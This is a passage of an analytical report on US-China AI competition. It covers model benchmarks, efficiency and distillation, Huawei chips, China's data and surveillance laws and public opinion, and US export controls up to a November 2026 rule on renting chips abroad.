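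Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in November 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported later that month that it could reach nine. In *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the technology commentator Michael Parekh says that it had been three to six months. The November figures are commentators' judgments, and they don't show whether the gap has widened. The gap also changes suddenly whenever either country releases a major model.

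The gap is wider on harder, more practical tasks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's V3.1 with leading American models. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as American ones from late 2024. Both found a clear gap, though only CAISI has an interest in American leadership. Both evaluations predate DeepSeek's V4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so they are better evidence of where Chinese models were weak than of how far behind they are today.

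### What public benchmarks miss

Scores on a test bunch together as models approach the maximum. A model that scores 98% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96%, though their scores differ by only two points. Such small differences have a large effect on long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13%. Developers can also train their models for well-known tests, which raises scores more than it improves everyday work.

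Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. American laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they use some of these for their own research. Chinese developers may hold some models back too, but they usually publish their models, so public tests probably miss less of what they can do. As AI progress speeds up, a six-month gap means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2023.

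The best model is not always the most useful, though. A company that sorts customer emails, for example, needs one that is good enough and cheap. With an open-weight model, it can also keep its data on its own computers, adapt the model, and continue using it even if the developer or a government cuts off access. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size, and that small models gained the most. They also found that Chinese and American researchers used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates.

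Chinese models do not always cost less. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. But because the weights are public, any data-centre company can offer a Chinese model and compete on price. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services thereby help Chinese models spread. The quality gap may therefore matter less for the adoption of Chinese AI than for research, cybersecurity and other work where the best model has a large advantage.

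### Efficient design

Chinese developers have become very good at saving compute. One method is a "mixture of experts", in which the model contains many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it does about one-eighteenth of the computation that a conventional model of the same size would need.

Chinese laboratories have also reduced the computation needed to process long texts. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the work. DeepSeek Sparse Attention quickly scans the earlier tokens, selects up to 2,048 of them, and does the full comparison only with those. For the last token of a 100,000-token document, that cuts full comparisons by a factor of almost 50. Kyle Chan noted in written testimony to a congressional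 committee that the Chinese company Z.ai had adopted DeepSeek's method. Moonshot developed a different method for Kimi, which handles up to a million tokens with far less memory.

DeepSeek also made real savings in training. It reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, less than a tenth of the 30.8 million that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from the same year. V3 scored higher on most tests in DeepSeek's own comparison. But DeepSeek's figure excludes experiments before the final run, and Meta's model was not designed to be especially efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek is more efficient than they are.

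Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards compute-saving methods after the 2022 export controls, relative to research elsewhere. This fits the common view that scarcity encouraged efficiency, though the timing alone does not prove it. Efficiency alone is unlikely to close the gap with the United States, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies can use them on many more chips.

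### Distillation

Distillation saves both compute and research, because a developer can train a model on good answers without discovering how to produce them. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two 32-billion-parameter models, one trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and the other on examples generated by the much larger R1. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, and the other solved 47%. DeepSeek distilled its own model, but the technique also works with another developer's.

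There is also evidence that Chinese companies have copied American models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is an interested party, but it can see its own traffic, so its account deserves some weight. The number of exchanges does not show how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

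Distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead. A developer can copy only the answers that a stronger model gives it, and still needs a capable model of its own to train on them. The method works less well when the stronger model's owner blocks suspicious accounts or never releases the model. If distillation accounts for much of China's recent progress, Chinese laboratories would do worse without access to American models than the small gap on benchmarks suggests.

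### Running models and training them

Huawei's chips can already run a popular model for large numbers of users. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's figures from live traffic appear in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek opens its Ascend inference code"):

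| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average length of input | 98,440 tokens |
| Median wait for the first token | 0.277 seconds |
| Writing speed for one user | 137.9 tokens a second |
| Input processed per chip, excluding stored results | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Input processed per chip, including stored results | 929,600 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip at off-peak prices | About 118 yuan ($18) an hour |

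These are good results, and users would find the service fast. However, the figure of 929,600 includes text the system had already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and could reuse its stored work on. This text made up 97.2% of the input. The chips processed only the remaining 2.8% from scratch, so the two figures for input differ by a factor of 36. If a chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would earn back its price in about seven weeks of constant use, not counting electricity and other equipment. The figures don't show what share of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's software also runs on Nvidia's chips, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek opens its DeepInfer inference framework, compatible with Nvidia and Ascend").

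Training a frontier model is harder than serving one to users. A company can divide users' requests among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others carry on. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow link or a software fault can hold up all of them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

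Chinese chips have improved since then. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are beginning to use them for training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, though perhaps slower and more expensive than on Nvidia's. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training but could use domestic ones at extra cost.

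Analysts disagree about how soon Huawei's software will be good enough. Epoch AI says it remains years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026) tested the 950PR themselves. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, they call Huawei's software and tools already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on them by 2027 or 2028. Analysts may disagree partly because they have different users in mind. DeepSeek has engineers who can rewrite low-level software for a new chip, while most companies want tools that work without such effort. DeepSeek has now published much of that work, including support for Ascend in several of its programming tools, which will make the switch easier for other Chinese companies. They will still need enough chips, and better software does not increase the number Huawei can make.

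## Does China face fewer limits on collecting data, and does that help its AI?

The Chinese state faces few effective limits on collecting personal data, but Chinese companies are more restricted. Police data have probably helped China's facial-recognition companies develop more products. There is little sign of a similar benefit for language models, which learn mostly from text, code and exercises that developers in many countries can obtain or make.

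The usual claim about data is that Chinese law permits more collection, the Chinese public tolerates more of it, and the extra data improve Chinese AI. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a government could film everyone without public objection but never let AI developers use the footage.

### What companies may collect

Four sets of rules matter most:

| Rules | In force since | Main effect |
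|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017 | Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal and other important data in China |
| Data Security Law | September 2021 | Ranks data by their importance to the state and restricts transfers of "important" data abroad |
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Limits when and how organisations may use information about people |
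| Measures on facial recognition | June 2025 | Restrict where and how organisations may scan faces |

On paper, Chinese companies face tighter limits on using personal data than many American ones. Article 13 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (translated by China Justice Observer) requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using someone's data, such as consent, a contract with that person or a legal duty. The law sets stricter conditions for sensitive information, including faces, health records and location. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million) or 5% of its previous year's revenue. The United States has no general national law of this kind and relies on state laws and rules for particular sectors, such as health care.

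Regulators have enforced these laws against large companies. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion at the time), partly for collecting 107 million items of passengers' facial data. But Didi had listed its shares in New York despite regulators' concerns, so the fine is not clear evidence of how strictly regulators protect privacy.

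The 2025 measures stop businesses from making a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would do. They also ban facial-recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. But they exempt the use of faces for research on facial recognition and for training algorithms. The general privacy law still applies to that work, so developers can't collect images of people's faces freely, but the exemption favours AI development.

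Data localisation, the requirement to keep data inside the country, doesn't give Chinese companies any more data, but it makes it harder for foreign companies to combine Chinese data with data from elsewhere. Article 38 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (reproduced in China Daily, 2021) requires a company that needs to send personal data abroad to first meet a condition such as passing an official security assessment or obtaining certification. Regulators exempted many smaller transfers in 2024.

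### What the state can obtain

The privacy law also covers government bodies, but much more loosely. Under Article 34, quoted in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*, they must follow legal procedures and not exceed what their duties require. Because those duties include public security, the limit rules out little. When a government body breaks the rules, its superiors can order it to correct the problem and discipline the staff responsible, according to Mondaq's *China's GDPR Is Coming*, a commentary on the draft law. The superiors judging a violation may have wanted the data themselves.

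The Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state-security agencies seek data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but the law doesn't require court approval.

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, describe how this works in one city in southern China, where they interviewed police officers in 2022:

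| Data | How police obtained them |
|---|---|
| Cameras in housing complexes | By asking directly, or through a city system linked to the cameras |
| Phone location, text messages and call records | With permission from city-level authorities |
| Social media, including the messaging app WeChat | With permission from a provincial command centre |

Officers preferred location tracking because it was accurate and easy to get. These officers could obtain far more data than an ordinary company could lawfully collect, though one city may not represent the country.

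The United States also watches its people on a large scale. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports that it had slightly more surveillance cameras per person than China by one count, 15.3 per 100 people against 14.4, and that the FBI could search 641 million facial images without a warrant. But American courts, legislatures and journalists can expose and restrict police surveillance, and Portland banned its city agencies from using facial recognition. People in China have much less power to stop the police from using a new source of data.

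Data that the Chinese state can access isn't necessarily available to AI developers. DeepSeek can't train on a suspect's WeChat messages just because the police can read them. Tencent, which owns WeChat, can't freely use the messages either, because it needs a legal ground under the privacy law.

### What people tell pollsters

Kostka and her co-authors surveyed internet users in four countries in August and September 2019. Their analysis covers the 6,099 people who had heard of facial recognition.

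| Share of respondents | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Oppose it | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept the central government as operator | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept private companies as operators | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

Chinese respondents were the most willing to let the government run the technology, but less willing than Americans to let companies run it. The survey therefore supports the claim that the Chinese public tolerates state surveillance, but not the claim that it accepts unrestricted use by companies. The researchers recruited people through mobile apps and matched the samples to each country's internet users by age, gender and region. The samples therefore exclude people who are offline, and perhaps underrepresent those most wary of technology.

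People who accept facial recognition may still care about privacy. In an earlier survey of 6,100 people in China, which Kostka and colleagues cite, 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted the option of traditional identification instead of a face scan.

Researchers have found similar support for social credit, a loose group of national and local programmes that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct, such as failing to pay debts. In opinion surveys, almost 80% of Chinese citizens support these programmes, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found the strongest approval among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka,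 2023) compared attitudes to facial recognition, contact-tracing apps and social credit, and classed up to 10% of Chinese respondents as doubters.

### How censorship and fear affect the answers

People can support a programme because they know little about it. The research that SCCEI summarises found that only 2.8% of 646 state media reports on social credit were at all negative. Only one of the negative reports mentioned political repression, in a single sentence. Yet at least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters through their social credit programmes.

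The same researchers also ran an experiment in 2019 with 750 students at three leading universities. Support for social credit was 12% lower among students who read that it could punish someone for criticising the government. Reading that it could punish a drunk driver did not raise support. Learning about repression reduced support more among students who got their news only from state media.

Chen and Zhan measured support for four kinds of surveillance in 2023, in two online samples totaling 2,133 people. All participants read about benefits such as catching criminals. Some also read that the state used surveillance to monitor citizens, to suppress dissent, or both. All participants rated each kind of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

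| Measure | Average support | Fall after reading about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | About 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | About 3.3 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phone location | About 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing phone use, including chats and searches | About 2.2 | 12.6% |

Participants accepted cameras much more readily than phone monitoring. Language-model developers might also have more use for records of chats, searches and purchases than for street video. Most participants were young internet users, so the averages may not hold for older or rural people.

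Some people may also hide their opinions. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka asked 4,507 people in 2023 to imagine being a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. In some versions of the story, Xiao Zhang learned that the authorities were recording his or her payments, travel and chats. Participants' attitudes worsened most when the surveillance targeted Xiao Zhang personally. But their answers about the government's real policies were 4.9% more positive than their answers about the story, and most of the story's effects on attitudes to those policies were not statistically significant. Participants may have been hiding criticism or finding ways to justify the surveillance they live with.

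A list experiment makes it safer for people to answer honestly. Researchers show one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as support for the Communist Party. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, more than 90% of people expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but the estimate from list experiments was only 50–70%.

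*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) also used list experiments and found that a majority trusted the central government, although direct questions exaggerated the figure. Exaggerated support therefore doesn't show that most Chinese people secretly oppose the government. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which people did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that a survey was affiliated with the Party. These studies concern support for the government, a more sensitive subject than face scans, so the gaps they found between direct and indirect answers can't be subtracted from the 67% who accepted facial recognition. That figure could be too high, but nobody knows by how much.

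Easier access to information might not change opinion quickly either. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. They did not look for politically sensitive news until they were temporarily encouraged to read it, which had a lasting effect on what they knew and believed.

### Is tolerance falling?

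Some people in China have fought data collection in court. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had started requiring annual pass holders to scan their faces. The court ordered the park to delete Guo's facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160. In 2021 an appeal court told it to delete his fingerprints as well. A few months later, the Supreme People's Court said that residents who refused a face scan could demand another way to enter their housing complex.

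The public has also objected to how officials use data. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to recover frozen deposits, and local officials turned the customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling. After an outcry, the city of Zhengzhou disciplined five officials. Chen and Zhan think living under pandemic controls may explain why their participants reacted so strongly to location tracking.

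These cases show that people object to some data collection and sometimes win. They are weaker evidence that tolerance is falling, because new laws also made it easier to complain. The surveys of 2019 and 2023 are hard to compare because they asked about different technologies. Still, educated and urban people may have become warier, since they supported social credit the most in Kostka's 2019 study but were less willing than others to accept phone tracking in Chen and Zhan's.

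The new limits mostly restrict companies. In July 2025 the government introduced a voluntary online identity service, which lets people prove who they are without giving a website their name or identity number. Companies that use it receive less personal data. But because the police ministry helps run it, critics fear the state will learn more about what people do online.

### Police video and facial-recognition companies

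The best evidence that state data help Chinese AI comes from facial recognition. A company that analyses street video for the police can train an algorithm on that video, then adapt it for shops that want to track customers. A 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured this effect in five steps:

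1. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them to almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.
2. They picked out companies whose first government contract was with a public-security agency, usually the police.
3. They called a contract "data-rich" if local authorities had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" if they had bought fewer.
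4. They counted the software products each company registered with the government and used a text classifier to separate commercial products from those for government use.
5. They compared how much each group's output changed after the first contract.

Any police contract may bring a company money, prestige and political connections, so the researchers tried to isolate the effect of the data by comparing companies that all had such contracts.

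Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce ones, equal to 20.2% of average output before the contract. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.9 products. The data-rich group had also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%, so work for the police had not displaced commercial work. David Yang, one of the researchers, suggested in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that the same algorithm could serve both kinds of customer, but called this speculation.

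Richer data explain only about a quarter of the increase in commercial output among companies with data-rich contracts. Their output rose by 7.7 products, but companies with data-scarce contracts also increased theirs, by about 5.8. The estimate assumes that no other advantage explains the difference between the two groups. The companies with data-rich contracts were larger to begin with, but both groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, and the result held with controls for size and past output.

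Beraja and colleagues also inferred access to data from the number of cameras nearby, without observing what video each company received or kept. They counted products rather than measuring the products' accuracy, and their classifier identified a product's intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. All the contracts predate the 2021 privacy law, which may have made police data harder to reuse. The study compares Chinese companies only with one another, so it doesn't show how much of China's strength in facial recognition, relative to other countries, comes from state data.

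Government demand matters as well as government data. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition. A company with a guaranteed customer can invest in new products even if it learns little from the customer's video.

### Why language models are different

A language model needs varied, well-written text more than records of individuals. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, far more useful writing than any police force could supply. Street video can help a system match faces but can't teach a model to write software. Private messages might make a chatbot's Chinese more natural, but they contain little science or code, and the model might repeat people's secrets.

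The exercises and feedback used later in training need few records of individuals either. Developers pay experts to write and grade answers, generate synthetic data with other models, and use distillation. They also learn from how customers use their products, which favours companies with many users but does not depend on weak privacy laws.

Less Chinese text is available for training AI than the number of Chinese speakers suggests. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, about 5% of the pages are in Chinese and more than 40% are in English. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside developers can't collect it. The number of websites in China fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023, as people moved to apps and the government tightened its control of the internet. Tencent and ByteDance control large private collections,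 so some Chinese laboratories have access to more data than others.

Censorship further reduces the supply of Chinese-language text. Website owners delete sensitive material, and China's content rules make developers filter what remains before they train a public chatbot. This probably harms a model's knowledge of history and politics more than its mathematics or programming. Chinese developers can make up for some of the shortage with English text and translation.

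Copyright may matter more than privacy here. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. China's rules for public AI services also require developers to respect intellectual property. If Chinese developers still face less risk of such claims, they have an advantage in obtaining books that is unrelated to surveillance.

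Experts have long disagreed about how much data matters. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the debate from early research, which showed that simple methods could work very well with enough data, to later findings that models improve predictably when developers increase data, model size and compute together. The policy scholar Ben Buchanan considered data "overvalued and overhyped" as a strategic choke point and thought chips gave the United States more leverage.

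The arithmetic of training supports Buchanan's view for large language models. The compute needed is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. A developer that doubles the data must therefore double the compute or halve the model. Extra data are worth much less to a laboratory that is short of chips, as China's are.

Small, specialised systems can be an exception. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. They also note that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters on modest chips. For such tasks, a small collection of the right images can be more useful than billions of ordinary records, and export controls on powerful chips do little to stop anyone from using such a collection.

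### Opening the government's data

Beraja and colleagues report that Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Much of it was of little use to AI developers, because departments and cities kept records in different formats and had little reason to share them. An official who releases data may be blamed for a leak but gains little if a company builds something useful with it.

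The National Data Administration has been trying to change this since 2023. In 2025 it opened a national register of public data and introduced rules for "authorised operation", under which a government lets a chosen company process public data and sell the resulting products without releasing the original records. This protects privacy better than publishing everything, but it helps the chosen company more than other developers. China also wants a larger role in data governance abroad. The World Data Organization is based in Beijing, and SESEC describes it as a complement to WAICO in Shanghai.

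Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said in August 2025 that the country had built more than 35,000 "high-quality" datasets totaling over 400 petabytes. Size is a poor measure of their value. At about four bytes per token, all the text used to train DeepSeek's V3 would take up only 0.06 petabytes, so most of the 400 petabytes must be either non-text data, such as images, video and sensor readings, or many copies of the same material. A better test would be whether developers outside government choose these datasets and build better models with them.

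### The advantage in each field

| Field | Most useful data | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Faces and street video | Clear advantage from police contracts and demand |
| Driving | Video and sensor readings from cars | Strong in China, weaker for roads abroad |
| Robotics | Recordings of physical tasks | Possible advantage from factories and state-backed training centres |
| Medicine | Linked patient records, scans and genetic data | Large population, but scattered records |
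| Language models | Text, code, exercises and feedback | No clear advantage, and a shortage of open Chinese text |

Data localisation helps Chinese companies in automated driving mainly by hindering foreign ones. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send its training video abroad, and that the US government would not let Tesla train its system in China. Chinese carmakers can collect video from their cars in China and train on it there. But roads, signs and driving habits differ elsewhere, so their systems would need American data to drive well in the US. Chinese companies will find it hard to collect that data because a US rule keeps Chinese software out of new connected cars from the 2027 model year.

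Robotics developers everywhere are short of data, because the internet contains few records of the forces and movements involved in physical work. Some pay people to steer robots through a task repeatedly to record this data. Shanghai opened a centre for this in January 2025, with room for more than 100 humanoid robots. China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, but most of them repeat fixed movements, which provide little useful data for training general-purpose robots. If China gains an advantage in robotics data, it will come from factories, workers and public money rather than from permissive privacy rules.

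China's population of 1.4 billion should help medical research on rare diseases, and public health insurance covers about 95% of people. But hospitals often use incompatible systems, and the privacy law treats health records as sensitive. The China Kadoorie Biobank, one of the country's best-known research collections, follows about 510,000 adults. The UK Biobank follows roughly as many, in a country with a twentieth of the population. A smaller country that can connect each patient's scans, treatments and outcomes may have better data than China for training medical AI.

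## What have foreign restrictions done so far?

American export controls have made advanced AI chips scarcer and more expensive in China, and Chinese developers say the shortage is holding back their models. The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Both effects took years to build up. Until recently, Chinese companies could still get a lot of American computing power by buying slightly weaker chips, drawing on stockpiles, smuggling, or renting abroad.

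### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. For AI chips, it relies mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-and-adds the chip can do per second, and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. At 16 bits, Nvidia's H100 does about 495 trillion multiply-and-adds a second, so it scores about 15,800. If a chip's score varies with the number of bits, the highest score counts.

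In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to send China any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as its best chips but had slower connections. BIS later dropped the connection test. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that under the revised thresholds, a score of 4,800 is enough by itself to require a licence, and a lower score can be enough if the chip packs a lot of performance into a small area. This density test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the requirement by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones that each score below 4,800.

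| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Never without a licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | With a licence, which BIS has considered case by case since January 2026 |
| B300 | 56,000 | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below another threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but reads from memory faster, which matters more when a model is generating an answer. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running models.

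Other controls are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. The United States restricts sales of advanced chipmaking equipment and forbids Americans to help advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the machines, adopted their own controls in 2023. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, except for older generations.

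The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts particular buyers through its Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods to a listed company. The rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan needs a licence to make AI chips for Huawei. But a listed company may have subsidiaries that are not on the list. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover them, but it suspended the rule six weeks later and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

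### Four years of changing rules

The first rules left a large gap, because the H800 could calculate about as fast as the H100. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 and also began to require licences for chips going to companies headquartered in China or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. Some exporters later doubted whether this requirement still applied, so BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains.

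In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, giving 18 close allies unrestricted access to computing power and capping it for most others. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

American policy on weaker chips changed direction twice in 2025. In April the government required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China, which left the company with billions of dollars of unsold stock. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such licences, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for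 Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review in January 2026.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that when the H20 was the best chip on sale to China, the best American chip had 23.6 times its score. On paper, the December decision to allow H200 sales lowered that ratio to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rules. The difference in performance per dollar halved, from 5.2 times to 2.6.

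### Beijing's own restrictions

Hardly any H200s arrived, though, mainly because China blocked them. The United States cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. Very few had shipped by July 2026, according to an American trade official, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Ten companies buying the maximum would have received 750,000 chips, with almost as much total computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make this year.

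Chinese officials had treated the H20 similarly. In the summer of 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. They probably want to protect Huawei's market and to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off again. China has therefore chosen to forgo a great deal of computing power in the short term, and some of its shortage in 2026 results from its own policy rather than from export controls.

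China has also retaliated with its own export controls. Since 2023 it has required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. A month later, under a trade truce, China suspended most of the new rare-earth controls and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries, so China's ability to retaliate has already weakened one American restriction.

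Concern about China's reaction may have weakened enforcement of US restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, to avoid a "blow up" with China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released its latest rule that month.

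### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent the use of chips they were barred from importing. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and let a laboratory in Beijing train a model on them.

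The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are for a data centre, wherever located, that will provide "a significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An operator also needs a licence to start serving such customers with chips it already has. Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

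The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". News reports gave other dates for the rule. ABC News said that it took effect immediately when the government released it on 16 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said that it would take effect in 90 days.

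"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 215 B300s. DeepSeek trained V3 in eight weeks on about 2,000 chips with roughly the H100's computing power. With 760 such chips, the same run would have taken about five months. A data centre can therefore rent out, without a licence, enough computing power for experiments and smaller models, but too little to train a new frontier model in a reasonable time. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between them.

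Companies can also keep renting if they get a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large ones. BIS requires reports and checks for this exemption, but it may be hard to tell from outside whether a cluster is ranking videos or training a language model.

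### Limits on investment and on American models

Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have also restricted American investment in Chinese AI. They ban investments in companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and require investors to report investments in those developing models above 10²³. V3's training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations (its active parameters multiplied by its training tokens and by six), so an investment in a developer working at that scale would have to be reported but would not be banned on that ground alone. The rules exempt most purchases of listed shares and largely exclude ordinary bank loans.

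American limits on investment in Chinese AI have had no clear effect on China's best models. American venture investment in China had already fallen steeply before the limits began, and Chinese laboratories have other sources of money. The limits probably matter more for young companies, which lose American investors' advice and contacts as well as their money.

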